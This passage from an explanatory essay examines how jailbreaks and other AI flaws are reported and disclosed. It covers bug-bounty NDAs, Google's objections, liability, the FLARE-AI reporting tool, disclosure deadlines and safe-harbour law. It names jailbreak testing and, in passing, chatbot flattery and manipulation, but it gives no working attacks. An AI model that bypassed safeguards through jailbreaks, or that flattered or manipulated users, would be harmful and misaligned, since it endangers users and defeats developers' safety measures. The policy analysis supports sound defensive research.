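A developer has an obvious reason to keep a jailbreak secret until it has a fix, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that reason. Anthropic also gives its bounty participants a list of dangerous questions and sometimes lets them test unreleased filters. Sharing either without a contract would be careless.

Secrecy after a fix is harder to defend. A repaired jailbreak might lead someone to a new variant, which is a good reason to withhold the exact prompt, but not to stop a researcher from telling a government or other developers that the flaw existed. Under the NDA, a participant who discovers that her jailbreak also works on OpenAI's model would apparently need Anthropic's consent before warning OpenAI. If she had found a cyber jailbreak and reported it through the open channel, she could have told both companies without needing consent.

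Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the company opened the cyber channel shortly after the US government forced Fable 5 offline. Another possible explanation is that a recipe for a biological weapon, unlike a software flaw, can't be patched once a jailbroken model has revealed it. That would justify stricter rules for prompts and replies in the biological programme, but not an indefinite ban on general descriptions.

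Anthropic expects participants in its biological programme to stay silent, with no set end date. When it reports flaws in other people's software, however, it waits for a set period before publishing details, and may publish sooner if that would help defenders against attacks already under way.

Strict confidentiality terms may also drive away good testers. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security company VulnCheck does not take part in any programme that prohibits public disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on OpenAI's bio bug bounty who found the work interesting but thought the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) "a lot to ask". They propose keeping NDAs for full prompts and harmful replies, but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and always allowing reports to governments and other affected developers. They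 also propose that developers publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

### Google's case against a programme for jailbreaks

Google's more basic objection, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report it, is that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Programmes built for software flaws are designed for cases where one report leads to one repair, after which the company can pay the finder and close the case. If a jailbreak results from how the model learned to refuse, the company may never be able to close the case.

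Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The quick repair of Fable 5 supports their position. It also slightly supports Google's, because the new classifier blocked one technique without fixing the underlying weakness.

But even if repairs take as long as Google says, that justifies longer deadlines, not refusing reports. CERT/CC already allows extra time for flaws that require changes to a standard. Outside examples are also more useful to a company that expects to spend two years on a problem than to one that can fix it in a week.

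One practical advantage of feedback buttons inside a product is that they can automatically record which version of a model someone used and how they accessed it. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need these details, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Google could keep the button and add a form for people who need to explain a method.

### How liability can discourage an answer

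A company may also have a legal reason not to want reports, since each one makes it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. If a researcher reports a jailbreak in March, an engineer replies that it looks serious, and someone uses it to hurt people in June, the reply is evidence that the company had known about the jailbreak for three months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks for this reason.

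American law addresses part of this problem. In federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies won't be afraid to make repairs. No general rule similarly protects a company that writes down a danger before anyone has been hurt.

Ignoring reports is a poor legal strategy, though. The researcher still has her e-mail, and an automated response helps prove that the company received it. A jury may think worse of a company that was warned and did nothing than of one that tried to fix the flaw and failed. The European Union's new rules on missing safety updates give companies another reason to act. Fear of liability therefore better explains why a company might not open a reporting channel than why it might ignore reports sent to an existing one.

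There is only circumstantial evidence that this fear affects how companies treat jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that it or any other company has ignored a report for that reason. Overworked staff or a badly monitored inbox could also explain why a report goes unanswered.

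### One report for many companies

Anthropic asks anyone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models to write separately to each company affected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations and could spend a day or more filling in forms.

Forms for reporting AI flaws have little in common. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents, and found forms with as few as seven fields and as many as 53. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. Only one, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, though attaching it to a report may be a crime. Many of the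 AI researchers they talked to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use for a particular flaw.

FLARE-AI is a free online tool for reporting AI flaws, released in July 2026 after consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, some of whom tested the form on real flaws they had found. The form starts by asking about child abuse material, and directs the person to the authorities instead of accepting it. A few questions then classify the flaw, so that the person sees only the relevant fields. Six fields are compulsory. The tool produces a report in a standard format that computers can read, and suggests which developers, security bodies and databases should receive it. The person can change the list, or download the report and send it privately.

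Jailbreak reports could go to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's staff will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where they think it worthwhile, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices. A jailbreak would then be handled much like the flaw in the video-call program, with an outside body able to publish if a company won't answer.

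At its launch, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Sending a dangerous prompt to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 11 percent. Finders could reduce this risk by sending a general description to everyone and the working prompt only to companies whose models it affects.

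Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse independent of any one developer. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one public standard, notify all affected companies and governments at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the flaw. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay them a bounty from a fund developers finance, and release figures on how often each company's models fail and how long repairs take.

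Those figures may be the most valuable part, because at present outsiders can't tell a company that fixes jailbreaks in a week from one that never does. But the design has weak points. A store of working jailbreaks for every leading model would attract thieves. The clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, which may deter the people who most want the anonymity that FLARE-AI offers. Companies take CERT/CC's deadline seriously because they know the centre will publish, so if developers fund the clearinghouse, it needs firm authority to publish without their consent.

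Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement that lets them share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use it more and to disclose how much they do. The agreement does not help someone outside the member companies who finds a jailbreak and gets no answer to their first report.

### How long should a finder wait?

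Evaluators who test models independently of their developers have begun to write their own rules for disclosing flaws. Transluce, a nonprofit, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from other flaws. Security vulnerabilities, such as universal jailbreaks and serious failures involving cyberattacks or biology, are clearly undesirable, could soon help an attacker do real harm, and have a feasible technical fix. For these vulnerabilities, Transluce generally warns the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the flaw.

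Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harmful replies to people with mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing such flaws. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Revealing that a chatbot flatters its users would give criminals little help and could immediately inform a parent choosing a chatbot for a child.

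This division is sensible, but universal jailbreaks don't fully fit the first kind. If Google is right that fixing them will take years of work, they lack the feasible fix that Transluce's definition requires. Open-weight models raise the same problem. In such cases, Transluce reserves the right to withhold details that would mainly help attackers. It also makes an exception for binding NDAs, so a developer that gives Transluce special access can still restrict what Transluce publishes.

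Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it, so outsiders can compare what an evaluator does with what it promised. The requirement does not oblige developers to answer evaluators.

MLCommons tests many models at once, and its benchmark ranks products instead of describing one defect, so there may be no single repair to wait for before publishing. Maple and colleagues treated every publication decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models.

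Maple and colleagues had planned to be just as careful with results on child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts told them that figures for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. They intend to publish those figures in later versions, once they can give reliable margins of error. They circulated preliminary results to members and outside experts before publication. The developers of the eight models could have blocked publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

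*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that academic researchers contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and say so in the paper. (NLP stands for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text.) Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model security published from 2019 to 2024. None reported following coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all.

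Some authors may have contacted a company without saying so in their paper. Many also tested older models, such as Google's BERT, for which a warning would have been less urgent, or models they had trained themselves, for which it would have been pointless. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, were no clearer about any contact with the companies. Lent and colleagues also suggest a practical reason. The field rewards experiments on large numbers of models, and a researcher can use one program to test 30 models but not to hold 30 careful conversations.

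| Who sets the period | Usual wait before publication | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Attacks shorten it, and difficult repairs lengthen it |
| Transluce | Up to 60 days for security flaws | Agreement with a developer that is working on a fix |
| Lent and colleagues | 60 to 90 days | Left to the researcher's judgment |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | Falls to 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |

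No single disclosure deadline will suit every jailbreak. A company that runs its own model can add a filter within weeks, so 45 days may be enough, but retraining the model may take months. A fixed deadline is still useful even if it is somewhat wrong, because the finder can extend it for a company that is making progress.

### Safe harbour

A researcher who tests a model for jailbreaks usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company could close her account or sue her, and in some circumstances a prosecutor could charge her. A safe harbour is a promise not to take such action against people who test in good faith, but it binds only whoever makes it.

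Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that, in its sole judgment, was done in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. That policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so it is doubtful that the promise covers jailbreaks. Someone who e-mails Anthropic a jailbreak, as the company invites people to do, may be admitting to a breach of its terms without protection. There is little sign that Anthropic wants to sue such people, but a cautious university lawyer may still advise a researcher not to send the e-mail. Bugcrowd, which hosts reporting programmes, also warns that broadly worded terms can deter people from looking for flaws, and it supports protecting from liability those who stay within agreed limits.

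In 2024, Longpre and other researchers asked developers for two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research, and a technical one would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts for doing it. A closed account can end a project at once, without a court case. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) presents a later paper by 34 authors, who drafted legal wording that any developer can adopt. They also proposed a standard report form, bounties for AI flaws and a central body to coordinate disclosure. In exchange, researchers would avoid harming real users, protect people's privacy and give companies a chance to fix flaws before publication.

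The platform HackerOne, which has long campaigned for better legal protection for independent researchers, supported these proposals in Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both earn money from running reporting programmes, so they would benefit if more developers opened them.

A company's promises to researchers do not bind the state. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, describe a long struggle in the United States to protect good-faith security researchers from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge such researchers. As Lent and colleagues point out, this guidance did not change the law, so the research may still be unlawful, and a later administration could withdraw the guidance. The guidance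 was also written for security flaws, and a model that gives racist answers has a serious fault that is not obviously a security flaw.

Copyright law is another possible obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, it considered a request to protect research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Office advised against it that October, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office's main reason was that the problems researchers described, such as closed accounts, came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

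The refusal left AI researchers dependent on each company's goodwill. It did not make the research illegal, and an older exemption for good-faith security research stayed in force. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

Since then, most of the change has come from outside American law. Anthropic's cyber channel lets anyone report jailbreaks of one model on clear terms. Britain has passed a law that gives the government power to create a legal defence for people authorised to test AI models for child abuse imagery, which shows that a legislature can protect a narrow kind of testing. Transluce has tried to put pressure on developers by reserving the right to publish without warning if a company has no reasonable policy with a safe harbour, or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to improve their terms, but publishing without warning would expose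 users, who have no say in those terms, to a publicly known flaw with no fix.

Developers can reasonably worry that a criminal caught jailbreaking a model will claim to have been doing research, and they can't tell from a conversation log whether that's true. A report that arrived before the developer noticed the jailbreak is much better evidence of good faith. A safe harbour could require researchers to report within, say, seven days of finding a jailbreak. A developer applying this rule has to give people somewhere to send reports.
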